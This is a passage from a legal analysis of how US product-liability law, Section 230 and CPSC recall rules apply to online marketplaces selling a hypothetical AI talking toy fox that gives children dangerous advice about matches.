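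The exception for an unreachable manufacturer fits marketplace goods from small foreign companies well, and the trial judge in *McMillan* thought the family had taken the first steps towards using it. But it could not help them, because the exceptions only restore the liability of sellers, and Amazon was not a seller. The result in Texas is odd, because a Dallas shop that bought and resold ten toy foxes could be liable in place of the missing toy company, while a marketplace that shipped thousands of the same fox from its warehouse would not be.

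The developer of the fox's AI model is in California, solvent and easy to sue. A shop could argue that the developer counts as a manufacturer because it made a component, so the exception does not apply. If a court agreed, the family would have only its uncertain claim against the developer.

### The fox in four states

The law of the family's own state will most likely govern their claim, but other families will buy the same fox in other states. We assume that the fox's advice about matches counts as a product defect in each state.

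| State | Listing-only fox | Fulfilled fox |
|---|---|---|
| California | Strict liability likely, following *Loomis* | Strict liability likely, following *Bolger* |
| Texas | Not a seller | Not a seller |
| Louisiana | Probably not a seller, for lack of possession | A seller, but liable only if it influenced the harmful feature or is the toymaker's alter ego |
| Ohio | Not a supplier, following *Stiner* | Unsettled |

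*Skaggs v. Amazon* (2021) is the best guide for the Louisiana fox, which the marketplace only listed. A state appeals court held that Amazon was not a seller because the third party had shipped the goods itself, and the Supreme Court of Louisiana later distinguished that case without overruling it. In Ohio, if the mother's fox came from the marketplace's warehouse, the family could argue that packing and shipping it gave the marketplace the control that was missing in *Stiner*. If they won that point, the marketplace could have to pay as if it had made the fox, because the toymaker is absent.

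The law is still changing elsewhere. Buchalter (2026) reports that in 2026 the Eighth Circuit asked the Minnesota Supreme Court whether a company that facilitates and fulfils a sale can be strictly liable for a third party's defective product. Washington's top court addressed a marketplace's liability for negligence in Scott v. Amazon. Federal safety law has its own definitions, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission reports that in November 2026 a court in Maryland upheld its orders against Amazon over goods that Amazon fulfilled.

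Fewer of these disputes may reach a judge in future. Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions* reported in August 2026 that Amazon's new conditions of use send most customers' legal claims to binding arbitration and bar class actions. Arbitrators' decisions do not create precedent. It is unclear whether the terms would bind a four-year-old who never agreed to them.

Small claims may not need a court ruling. Doberneck notes that since September 2021, Amazon has promised to pay claims under $1,000 for injury or property damage from defective products, which Amazon says account for more than 80% of cases. A serious burn would cost far more than $1,000, and above that limit Amazon says only that it "may" step in.

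### A warehouse and a remote model

When a marketplace stores a defective battery, the defect is in its warehouse. Staff could take a sample from the shelf, have a laboratory charge it until it fails, and learn something about the rest of the batch. But the fox's advice about matches comes from the toymaker's server. Staff could pair a fox with a phone and talk to it, but they wouldn't need a warehouse for that, because they could buy a fox from the Hong Kong firm.

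So physical custody is a poor guide to responsibility for what the fox says. Custody does let the marketplace quarantine unsold foxes within hours and destroy them, as Amazon ordinarily does with inventory in its possession once it suppresses a listing, but it gives the marketplace no power over foxes already sold. A rule that makes the marketplace liable for a fox it stores and ships, but not for one it only lists, would rest on a difference unrelated to the fault.

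Title is no better a test for AI toys. A shop that buys AI plush foxes outright and resells them never owns the model or the toymaker's instructions, and neither does the mother who buys one. In Texas, the shop would be a seller of the plush toy, but it could still argue that it didn't sell the toy's conversations.

The California approach is the easiest to adapt to AI products because it depends on the marketplace's influence over the seller, not on who handled the product. A marketplace cannot rewrite the fox's instructions, but it can refuse to list a talking toy until the maker names the model and produces test results. In *Bolger*, the court relied on Amazon's similar power over batteries. The comparison is limited because battery safety certification rests on established standards and laboratories, and a certified battery stays much the same after the sale. Justice Wiley thought liability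 was justified because Amazon's precautions were cheap and effective, so his reasoning becomes weaker if comparable checks for AI toys turn out to be expensive or unreliable.

Checking can also create legal risk. Suppose a marketplace requires AI toymakers to use one of five approved models, and a fox running one of them gives the advice about matches. In Louisiana, the family could argue that the marketplace had influenced the feature that caused the burn, which would make it a manufacturer under the statute. In Texas, a marketplace that had bought and resold the fox might lose its innocent seller protection for helping with the design. Requiring a toy to pass a test carries less legal risk than choosing its model, because the toymaker still decides how to pass. In California, a marketplace gains little by not checking, because *Loomis* counted Amazon's power to demand certification against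 it whether or not Amazon had used that power on the hoverboard.

An app store that sells the phone-only version of the fox typically takes a percentage of the price, much as Amazon did in *Loomis*. A California court could treat the store as a retailer if it accepted that an app is a product. The Texas test is awkward to apply because app users normally get a licence rather than title. In Louisiana, lawyers would have to argue about whether a company can have physical custody of a file.

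## Negligence claims and the Section 230 defence

If a court does not consider the marketplace a seller, a family can still sue it for negligence. The jury looks at what the company knew and what it did about it. The family has to show that the marketplace owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the harm.

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Under it, skipping a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a consumer group warns the marketplace about the toy fox when 2,000 of the 3,000 have been sold. On the invented figures used earlier, those 2,000 foxes cause about $73,000 of harm a year. If an email to buyers led a third of families to switch the fox off,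 it would prevent about $24,000 of that. Checking the complaint and sending the email might cost $2,000, so doing nothing would look careless.

In American courts, the marketplace's second defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. If the defence succeeds, no jury considers whether the marketplace was careless.

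### Scott v. Amazon

On 19 February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court let four families go ahead with negligence claims against Amazon. Their relatives, aged 17 to 27, had died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying a hazardous chemical on the site. Justice Whitener wrote the court's opinion in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026). The case was at the pleading stage, so the justices assumed the families' allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them.

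The families alleged that the chemical had no legitimate household use at the purity Amazon sold, and that Amazon did not check buyers' ages. They said its recommendation software steered people who viewed the chemical towards other products that made the misuse easier. They also said Amazon deleted one-star reviews in which grieving relatives described what had happened.

Much of the complaint concerned what Amazon knew. Bereaved parents had allegedly contacted its customer service as early as 2018, and Amazon later received a letter from Congress. In March 2021 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration wrote to Amazon and to one of the brands. That brand immediately withdrew its product, but Amazon allegedly kept selling others until at least October 2022.

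A lower appeals court had dismissed the suits because it regarded suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Amazon, as a product seller, had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from selling the chemical. A jury would have to decide whether these deaths were foreseeable enough to fall within that duty, whether Amazon was careless, and whether its carelessness caused the deaths.

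Amazon objected that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a retailer to stop selling a product, and that a single report might expose it to a lawsuit. The court replied that Amazon was overstating the effect of a refusal to dismiss and could still raise its defences later. The court was right about the procedure, but its answer leaves open how many complaints should oblige a marketplace to act. The allegations in *Scott* are an easy case in this respect because they include years of warnings from several sources.

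In a separate opinion, Justice González compared Amazon's recommendations to a shop's placing dangerous items together on one shelf. A toy fox could raise the same issue if the marketplace's software promoted it to people searching for presents for three-year-olds.

*Scott* is less helpful against a marketplace that only lists other companies' goods. According to Justice Mungia's separate opinion, the families alleged that Amazon itself owned and possessed the chemical it sent to two of the four. The majority also had no reason to discuss Section 230.

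### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court ruled in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995) that an online service was responsible for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that moderated nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some bad material without becoming responsible for everything they left up.

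Under Section 230(c)(1), a court may not treat an online service (an "interactive computer service", in the statute's terms) or its users as the "publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". Courts usually apply a three-part test from Barnes v. Yahoo! (2009), as the legal research service Midpage notes. The law protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
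2. the plaintiff's claim treats it as a publisher or speaker; and
3. the information in question came from someone else.

An online marketplace easily meets the first condition. It usually meets the third as well, because sellers write the listings and supply the photographs. Most of the argument is therefore about the second, whether the claim treats the marketplace as a publisher. Publishing here includes deciding whether to put up, take down or change what someone else has written.

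Knowing about a bad post does not normally remove a service's Section 230 protection. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a man told AOL that someone was posting fake advertisements with his phone number, but the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his negligence claim. The judges feared that if a complaint created liability, services would delete anything that anyone complained about. A marketplace can therefore know enough to support a negligence claim and still win under Section 230.

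### A replacement airbag on eBay

The suit over Destiny Byassee's death shows how much the defence can matter. Byassee, who was 22, drove a 2020 Chevrolet Malibu that had been in an earlier crash. In November 2022 the Florida repair shop that rebuilt the car bought a replacement airbag from an eBay seller called "ffnn2002". The car later passed through an auction company and a dealer to Byassee, who did not know about the replacement airbag. When she crashed in June 2023, the airbag ruptured and metal shrapnel killed her, according to Morton (2026), in *eBay Bans Airbag Sales After Deadly Replacement Parts Draw Federal Scrutiny*.

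In 2024, her estate sued the companies involved in supplying and fitting the airbag, and it added eBay in March 2025. On 17 February 2026, two days before the ruling in *Scott*, a Florida judge dismissed the claims against eBay with prejudice, which means the estate cannot file them again. The estate's case was that eBay should have reviewed the listing, seen that it broke the site's rules and removed it. The judge regarded that as an editorial decision, which Section 230 protects. Nobody alleged that eBay had written the listing or handled the airbag.

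The case continued against Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology (DTN), the Chinese company whose initials were on the inflator. In June 2026 a jury in Broward County awarded the family $603 million, including $360 million in punitive damages. Collecting the money from a company in north-eastern China will be difficult. DTN has suggested that the inflators were counterfeits.

eBay might have won even without Section 230. In a letter to the federal vehicle safety regulator, eBay (2026) wrote that it first learned of this airbag when the estate sued it, almost two years after the crash. It said it was not aware of any widespread problem with DTN airbags until October 2025, when the regulator contacted it. In *Scott*, by contrast, the families describe complaints that came in years before the deaths. But the dismissal meant that the estate's lawyers never got to test eBay's account by examining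 its records.

eBay had rules for airbags, too. It had limited listings to approved sellers since 2020, so either an approved seller supplied the part or the listing slipped past eBay's checks.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had more success in getting information. In January 2026 it issued a special order requiring eBay to identify the relevant seller accounts and buyers, and every listing in the previous ten years through which eBay had learned that someone sold a substandard or counterfeit airbag. eBay objected that it only published sellers' listings and did not sell vehicle equipment. It still answered, but said it did not keep the records needed for a complete reply about the ten years of listings. In April the NHTSA banned the sale and import of the inflators, which it linked to ten deaths.

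eBay then announced that from 24 September 2026 no seller could list airbags or airbag inflators, citing a review of the risks to its users. Related parts without an inflator, such as crash sensors, are still allowed. So eBay made the change that the estate said it should have made, but only after it had won in court, and without paying the family anything.

### Other wins for eBay and Google

Section 230 has also defeated a government lawsuit. In September 2023 the U.S. Justice Department sued eBay under environmental laws over hundreds of thousands of products, including pesticides, paint remover and, according to TechSpot, 343,000 devices for evading vehicle pollution controls. Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed United States v. eBay a year later. She ruled that Section 230 applied because eBay's support for sellers did not "materially contribute" to what made the products unlawful, according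 to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules eBay Not Liable for Selling Harmful Products* (2024). She also held that eBay was not the seller of some of the products, since it never had possession or title. eBay still relied on the decision in its March 2026 letter to the NHTSA and mentioned no appeal. Section 230's exception for federal criminal law did not apply because the case was civil.

Section 230 has protected app stores too. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet reports that the plaintiff in Hemry v. Google, decided on 28 September 2026, had downloaded a fraudulent investment app called Watsans from the Google Play store. He argued that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe. A federal judge in California found that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed him to amend them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The ruling is surprisingly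 broad, since a company's own advertising is not information from somebody else. An amended complaint that quotes specific promises by Google might do better.

Plaintiffs have also argued that Section 230 covers speech, not software. A federal court in California rejected that argument in Coffee v. Google, a case about games with gambling-like features, as JD Supra recounts. This makes it harder to hold the store liable for the phone-only version of the toy fox than for the plush one, because the app is itself a kind of information that the toymaker provides and the store distributes.

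### When selling is not publishing

Courts have also rejected the Section 230 defence in several marketplace cases. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon*, the Fourth Circuit ruled that Amazon was not the seller of the headlamp that started a fire. But it held that Section 230 would not have protected Amazon, because the insurer's claim was about a defective headlamp and did not depend on anything in the listing. The California Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *Bolger*, where the claim rested on Amazon's role in selling and delivering the battery.

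In *Oberdorf*, the dog collar case, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar claims about Amazon's role in the sale but did bar the claim that Amazon should have added or edited warnings. The court later vacated the whole decision, so neither holding is binding.

Lee v. Amazon (2022) went further in the plaintiff's favour. Third parties had offered skin-lightening creams on Amazon that allegedly contained mercury. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before knowingly exposing them to certain toxic chemicals. The California Court of Appeal held that the duty to warn came from Amazon's own conduct in supplying the creams. Amazon could meet it by posting its own warning, without changing the seller's text.

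A company may also have to warn users about a danger it learns of from an outside source. In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking site for models knew that two men were using it to find victims and did not warn its users. The Ninth Circuit let her claim proceed because the company could have given a warning without removing or editing any posts. In Doe v. Grindr (2025), the same court rejected a broader claim and held that a publisher has no duty to warn users about a general possibility of harm. A letter saying that AI toys can be risky would probably not create a duty to warn under *Grindr*, but one that names the fox and quotes what it said about matches looks closer to the specific knowledge alleged in *Internet Brands*.

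A pending Ninth Circuit appeal may affect both app stores and marketplaces for physical goods. Gamblers have sued Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style apps that sell virtual chips for real money. In September 2025 Judge Edward Davila ruled that Section 230 protects the companies when they host the apps but not when they process payments for the chips (MediaPost, *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*). He still dismissed most of the claims, because many states' gambling laws did not apply to the companies (Bloomberg Government, *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions*, 2025). If the Ninth Circuit agrees with him about payments, a marketplace that collects money for a toy fox will have a weaker defence than one that only advertises it.

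### The dividing line and its critics

Most of these decisions fit one test: whether the marketplace could have done what the plaintiff wanted without reviewing, changing or removing what its sellers posted. The Ninth Circuit applied a version of this test in HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019), when it upheld a city law against processing bookings for unregistered holiday homes. The websites could comply by refusing those bookings while leaving the listings up.

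But a plaintiff can describe the same failure in two ways. Byassee's estate argued that eBay should have removed a listing, and lost. It could have argued instead that eBay should have refused to take payment for the airbag. eBay would have replied that the only sensible way to refuse payment is to remove the offer, and that it could not know which payments to refuse without reading the listings.

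In its brief in the casino case, Google (2026) asks the court to treat the whole transaction as publishing, arguing that distributing content for pay is a publishing activity and that payment processing is a neutral tool. This argument has some merit, since a bookshop still distributes speech when it charges for a book. The gamblers' lawyers, Balabanian, Logan and colleagues (2026), argue in *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* that selling and taking payment are separate from publishing.

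In a brief supporting the gamblers, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) proposes applying Section 230 only when a claim would create a "moderator's dilemma", in which a service that removes some bad content has to guarantee that none is left. This test stays close to Congress's reason for passing the law, but some marketplace cases would still be difficult. A marketplace would face little of this dilemma if it had to stop selling one named toy after a warning, but a great deal if it had to find every unsafe toy among millions of listings.

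Other critics think courts have already narrowed Section 230 too far. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, law professor Eric Goldman insists that a decision to leave something up deserves as much protection as a decision to remove it. When a court rejected a negligence claim against Google for carrying the messaging app Telegram, Goldman (2022) argued in *Section 230 Protects Google for Including Telegram In Its App Store* that an app store cannot control what an app's users do, so liability would give it a reason to remove every app that carries users' posts. This argument does not apply well to an AI toy, because the harmful words come from the product itself and the toymaker can change how it behaves.

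In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Judge Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it Section 230 protection. A marketplace that loses on Section 230 early in a case in that circuit may now have to hand over documents and go to trial before it can appeal. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *Section 230 stories* on the technology site Techdirt, object that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that small services will suffer more than Meta, which can afford the lawyers. The change also gives an injured family a better chance of seeing the marketplace's complaint records.

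Massachusetts state courts are moving in the same direction. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) argues that the state's highest court, in a suit over Instagram, severely limited Section 230 there and perhaps eliminated it.

For physical products, the case for a narrower defence seems stronger to us. Section 230 exists to protect online speech, and a marketplace that stops selling a plush toy does not silence anyone's opinion. A rule that applies only after a specific warning would largely answer the marketplaces' best objection, which is that they have too many listings to check.

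### The fox after a warning

Suppose a consumer group writes to the marketplace on 1 November to report that a toy fox its testers bought explained three times how to light a match. The letter includes the recordings and a link to the listing. The marketplace sends an automatic reply and does nothing else. The boy in Ohio, whose fox arrived in October, burns his hand on 20 November. A girl in Seattle, whose father bought her fox on 10 November, burns hers a week later.

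The letter makes negligence much easier for both families to argue, because the marketplace can no longer say that the danger was unforeseeable. The girl's family could also rely on *Scott*, which binds trial courts in Washington, though a marketplace that only listed the fox would dispute that it was a product seller. The effect of Section 230 on these claims depends on which failure each family mainly bases its case on.

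| What the marketplace did wrong, according to the family | Is Section 230 likely to bar the claim? | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Left the listing up after 1 November | Yes, in most courts | *Byassee*, *United States v. eBay* |
| Shipped foxes from its warehouse after 1 November | Probably not | *Erie*, *Bolger* |
| Took payment for foxes after 1 November | Unsettled | Casino-app appeal |
| Did not warn people who had already bought one | Courts disagree | *Lee* and *Internet Brands* against part of *Oberdorf* |
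| Wrote or improved the toy's misleading description | Probably not | *Bouck* |

The boy's best claim is that the marketplace did not warn his mother. She bought the fox before the letter arrived, so removing the listing on 1 November would not have helped him, but an email might have. The marketplace had her address and could have written to her without changing or removing the listing.

The girl's claim depends more on the delivery route. If the Hong Kong firm posted the fox itself, the marketplace can say, as eBay did, that it only carried the listing. If the fox came from the marketplace's warehouse, staff could have stopped the parcel. The family can then respond to a Section 230 defence by basing its claim on the marketplace's storing and shipping of the fox, which is plainly not publishing.

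Bouck v. Meta (2026), in the final row, concerned AI tools that Meta offered to advertisers. A federal court in California held that Meta could lose its Section 230 protection if its AI enhanced deceptive advertisements, and Tushnet remarks that the court reached this result fairly easily. A marketplace that uses AI to rewrite its sellers' descriptions could run the same risk. If the seller writes "talks about anything" and the marketplace's software changes it to "safe, educational conversation for ages 3+", the new phrase is arguably the marketplace's own.

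The marketplace might also argue that Section 230 protects it because the fox's advice about matches was information that someone else provided. But the marketplace did not publish that advice, because the conversation ran between the toymaker's server and the boy's bedroom. The families would be suing over the supply of a dangerous toy, much as Bolger sued over a dangerous battery.

### Whether testing increases the risk

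A lawyer might advise the marketplace not to test AI toys, so that it can say it did not know about any danger. If it tests the fox, hears the advice about matches and sells the toy anyway, the test report would be key evidence at trial and could also support punitive damages.

Section 230 gives marketplaces no reason to avoid testing. Congress wrote the law so that services would not lose protection by looking for bad material, and Section 230(c)(2) separately protects good-faith decisions to remove it. Testing adds legal risk through claims that Section 230 does not cover, such as those about shipping and warnings.

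Ignorance is a weak defence to those claims, because negligence covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered as well as those the defendant actually knew about. Marketplaces also often learn of dangers without testing anything. In *Scott*, Amazon allegedly learned of the danger from parents, Congress and a regulator. A marketplace that sells thousands of talking toys will receive complaints about some of them.

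Taking a precaution can create a duty to take it properly. In Fox v. Amazon, the Tennessee hoverboard case, Amazon had emailed buyers about reported safety issues without mentioning fires or explosions. The Sixth Circuit let the family pursue a claim that Amazon had taken on a duty to warn by sending the email and had then warned carelessly. A marketplace could face a similar argument if it tested toys for bad language and gave them a "safety checked" badge without testing how they answered questions about fire.

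The badge might also lead a mother to rely on the marketplace's check instead of trying the fox herself before giving it to her son. Because the badge is the marketplace's own statement, Section 230 should offer the marketplace little help, although *Hemry* shows that courts can apply the defence generously even then.

Evidence rules reduce the problem slightly. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a later precaution to prove earlier carelessness, and most states have a similar rule. For instance, a plaintiff generally could not use eBay's airbag ban to prove that eBay was careless in 2022. However, many courts apply the rule only to the precaution, not to the test or investigation that led to it.

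Testing increases a marketplace's exposure mainly when the marketplace gets a bad result and does nothing. A marketplace that removes the fox and writes to its buyers within a few days will have good evidence of reasonable care, even if a child has already been hurt. Ambiguous results, such as one odd answer in five hundred, are harder to deal with. A marketplace that tests many toys will collect many of these, and after an accident any one of them may look like a warning it ignored.

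### Bills in Congress

Several bills would repeal Section 230. The US Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced with eight other senators from both parties, would do so two years after becoming law. Durbin's office says in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) that the purpose is to let people harmed online take companies to court. Representative Harriet Hageman's bill would end the protection after 31 December 2026, but LegisLetter's *H.R. 6746* (2026) listed it in committee in April with no cosponsors. Representative Jimmy Patronis's bill (2026) would take effect immediately. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, describes such bills as a way to create urgency for lawmakers to pass other online safety laws.

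Repealing Section 230 would give the families in Ohio and Seattle only limited help. The marketplace could no longer defend leaving the listing up as an editorial decision, but each family would still need to prove that the marketplace owed a duty, was careless, and caused the harm through that carelessness. Repeal also would not make the marketplace a seller under Texas law.

A narrower measure has better prospects. Durbin and Josh Hawley want to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the measure is in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, and that Durbin hopes it will pass before he retires in January. The measure would not cover a toy's advice about matches.

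On 16 November 2026 the two senators introduced another bill, which would stop companies from using arbitration agreements made before a dispute in cases where a minor was harmed online. The bill could help families whose marketplace accounts require arbitration, but they would have to persuade a court that a child burned at home after talking to a toy connected to a remote server was harmed online.

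## Who has to recall a dangerous product

A recall is meant to deal with the other foxes already sold, which compensating the family in Ohio would not affect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees American recalls under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which covers toys and most household goods. The commission can act against a company even if no family has sued it.

### From the first report to the last refund

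A recall usually begins with a report from a company. Foley's *The CPSC and Amazon* explains that manufacturers, distributors and retailers must "immediately inform the Commission" when they learn that a product breaks a safety rule. They must also report a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC rules give a company 24 hours to report once it has information that reasonably supports such a conclusion, and normally up to ten working days to investigate first. A distributor or retailer can meet this duty by writing to the manufacturer and sending the CPSC a copy. Amazon's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) puts the maximum civil penalties, as of 2021, at $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a series.

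CPSC staff then assess how serious the danger is. Under a program called Fast Track, a company can avoid the staff's formal finding if it stops sales and starts a recall within 20 working days. Most recalls are voluntary, meaning that the company and the staff negotiate the terms.

If the company refuses, the commissioners can vote to bring a case against it. An administrative law judge hears the case, and the commissioners can then review the judge's decision. They can order a recall only if they find that the product presents a substantial product hazard, that a notice is needed to protect the public adequately, and that any remedy they order is in the public interest.

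The notice usually includes a press release and messages to known buyers. The CPSC typically requires at least two rounds of those messages, according to its final order against Amazon, *Decision and Order Approving Notification and Action Plan*. Once the company begins to repair, replace or refund the product, it reports how many units it has dealt with, and nobody may sell the recalled product.

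Most buyers don't respond to recalls. At a 2017 workshop, CPSC staff said companies had corrected about 65% of recalled units overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Stock in a warehouse is much easier to retrieve. These figures are old but remain the best known. If owners of the toy fox responded at the 6% rate, a recall of 2,000 foxes would correct 120 of them.

### Who has the duty

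The CPSC can order a company to recall a product only if the company fits one of three definitions in the Act. A fourth definition exempts companies that only move or store goods.

| Role | Definition, in short | In the fox's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Makes or imports the product | The toymaker in Shenzhen, and whoever imports the foxes |
| Retailer | Receives the product to sell it to consumers | The Hong Kong firm, or the marketplace in its own retail sales |
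| Distributor | Receives the product for distribution, and is neither of the above | The marketplace in a fulfilled sale, according to the CPSC |
| Third-party logistics provider (exempt) | Only receives, holds or transports the product, and never owns it | A parcel carrier |

More than one company can have a duty to recall the same product. If the toymaker is abroad and ignores letters, the CPSC can turn to someone closer. Amazon and the CPSC have spent five years arguing about whether a marketplace that fulfils a sale has this duty too.

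### Amazon and the 400,000 products

Between January 2020 and March 2021, the CPSC told Amazon about three groups of products that third parties had sold through Fulfilled by Amazon. Some children's sleepwear did not meet flammability rules, some hair dryers had no protection against electrocution in water, and some carbon monoxide detectors failed to sound within 15 minutes at 400 parts per million.

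Amazon says it blocked sales, destroyed the stock in its warehouses and emailed all 376,009 buyers. It also credited their accounts with more than $21 million, or about $56 each. The CPSC wanted a formal recall, and in July 2021 its commissioners voted 3–1 to bring a case covering more than 400,000 items.

Amazon did not dispute that the products were hazardous. It argued that it was a logistics provider, which the Act defines as a company that "solely receives, holds, or otherwise transports a consumer product" without taking title. In July 2024 the commissioners unanimously rejected that argument, writing that "this is not a close case". They accepted that a logistics provider may do small related jobs, such as taking inventory or checking a damaged box. But Amazon also ran the store where people bought the goods, policed prices, answered customers' questions and handled returns.

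Amazon reads "solely" differently, as limiting only what a company does to distribute a product. It argues that a company should not lose its exemption for running a website and helping customers, because these are not distribution. Amazon also points out that Congress added the exemption in 2008, a year after Fulfilled by Amazon began, and that the CPSC's acting chairman said in 2021 that the statute was "not perfectly clear".

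The commissioners' reading seems more natural to us, because a company that takes the order and the payment, then ships the goods, does more than store and move them. The timing of the exemption is weak evidence. The complaint connects the exemption with Fulfilled by Amazon by citing a shipping magazine's 2007 description of the new service, which does not show that Congress had the service in mind. Amazon is right, though, that the Act's definitions date from 1972 and fit online marketplaces poorly.

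### Whether Amazon had already done enough

The two sides also disagreed about what makes a recall effective. Amazon called its response "100% effective" because it had reached and repaid every buyer. The commissioners objected that its emails described only "potential" safety issues, according to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Develop Remediation Plans to Notify Purchasers and the Public*. They also objected that buyers received the credits whether or not they got rid of the product, which meant a parent could spend the $56 and leave a faulty detector on the wall.

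In January 2025 the commissioners set out what Amazon had to do. CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies* lists the main requirements:

- Amazon must email the original buyers, put a notice on each buyer's "Your Orders" page and post the recalls on its website.
- It must notify the sellers.
- It must refund the full price to anyone who proves that they destroyed or disposed of the product.
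- It must send the CPSC monthly progress reports for five years.

Amazon won several smaller points. The CPSC's lawyers had asked for two rounds of emails, but the commissioners required only one because the order page would also carry a notice. The commissioners also declined to order Amazon to stop distributing the products, since it had already done so.

Amazon sued in federal court in Maryland in March 2025. It argued that the Act does not allow a second refund for something a company has already refunded, and that more warnings would make shoppers pay less attention to all of them. It also argued that the Act allows only "public notice" or mail here, and that a notice on a private order page is neither. It added that compelling it to send the notices would violate its freedom of speech.

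Its complaint about the refund is partly justified, because Amazon paid most people years before the CPSC's own process would have. But a refund that requires proof of disposal gives people a reason to dispose of the product that an automatic credit doesn't. In future, a marketplace could pay part of the refund at once and the rest when the buyer submits a photograph of the destroyed product.

Amazon also challenged the CPSC's structure, because the law let the president dismiss commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed three commissioners in May 2025, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissals, following a Supreme Court ruling about another agency (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling does not necessarily undo the order against Amazon,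 because under Collins v. Yellen (2021) a company challenging an agency's decision on this ground generally has to show that the restriction on dismissals harmed it.

### The judgment of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the court granted the CPSC summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial, and dismissed Amazon's complaint. The court's reasons are not publicly clear. The CPSC's announcement does not give them, and Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Law report, describes the order as sealed. However, the announcement links to an order, so the seal may cover only part of what the court issued.

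The CPSC cannot order a mere logistics provider to recall products, so the result is hard to reconcile with Amazon's main argument that it was one. But other marketplaces cannot tell from the result which of Amazon's activities mattered. A company that stores and ships goods for an independent website, without running the shop, would not know how close it is to being subject to a recall order.

Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have appealed by early December and has until late January 2027 to do so. An appeal would go to the Fourth Circuit, which ruled in *Erie* that Amazon was not the seller of a headlamp it had shipped. That decision applied Maryland's liability law, so it would not settle what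 the federal safety law means by "distributor".

The commissioners had suspended their order until 14 days after the court's final judgment, so it should take effect on 8 December 2026 unless the CPSC or a court extends the suspension. By then, some buyers will have owned their carbon monoxide detectors for seven years.

### Products the marketplace only lists

The CPSC's order covers only goods that Amazon fulfilled, and the Act offers much less support for extending it to sales where the marketplace only lists the product. The Act defines a distributor as someone "to whom a consumer product is delivered or sold" for distribution. If the Hong Kong firm ships the fox directly to Ohio, nobody delivers or sells it to the marketplace. The definition of a retailer raises the same problem. A marketplace would probably also invoke Section 230 as a defense, which defeated the Justice Department's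 suit against eBay.

The CPSC would have a better argument once a recall was in force, because the Act then forbids anyone from selling the product or offering it for sale. The Hong Kong firm would plainly break that rule by keeping its listing up. It is less certain that the marketplace "offers" the fox when it displays someone else's listing and takes the payment. The European Union avoids some of this uncertainty by giving marketplaces their own recall duties.

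A seller can also switch between the two kinds of sale. According to Amazon's complaint, sellers may stop using its fulfilment service at any time and take their goods back. A seller who expected trouble could start posting the toy foxes itself. Buyers would then lose the one nearby company that the CPSC could order to recall them, even though the toys would be just as dangerous.

The phone-only version of the fox is even less likely to be covered by the Act, which applies to an "article" and its component parts. The plush toy is an article, and the CPSC could call the app that makes it talk a component, but an app sold by itself isn't part of any physical article.

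### When the seller does not answer

The Amazon case is an example of what happens when sellers are hard to reach. Amazon asked the sellers of the three groups of products to recall them. It later wanted to tell buyers that the sellers "have not responded to the CPSC" and had not cooperated, but the commissioners kept that sentence out of the notices.

When no company cooperates, the CPSC can publish its own warning telling people to stop using the product. It can also go to court. In 2026 the government asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to block the import and sale of Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which had allegedly caused hundreds of home fires. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* reports that the government relied on a rarely used provision. That description fits section 12 of the Act, which lets a court order a recall or other relief when a product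 presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury.

Customs officers can enforce an import ban at the border without the seller's cooperation. A ban would keep new foxes out of the country, but it would do nothing about the 2,000 already in American homes. Someone would still have to find the buyers and pay for refunds.

### Whether harmful words are a product hazard

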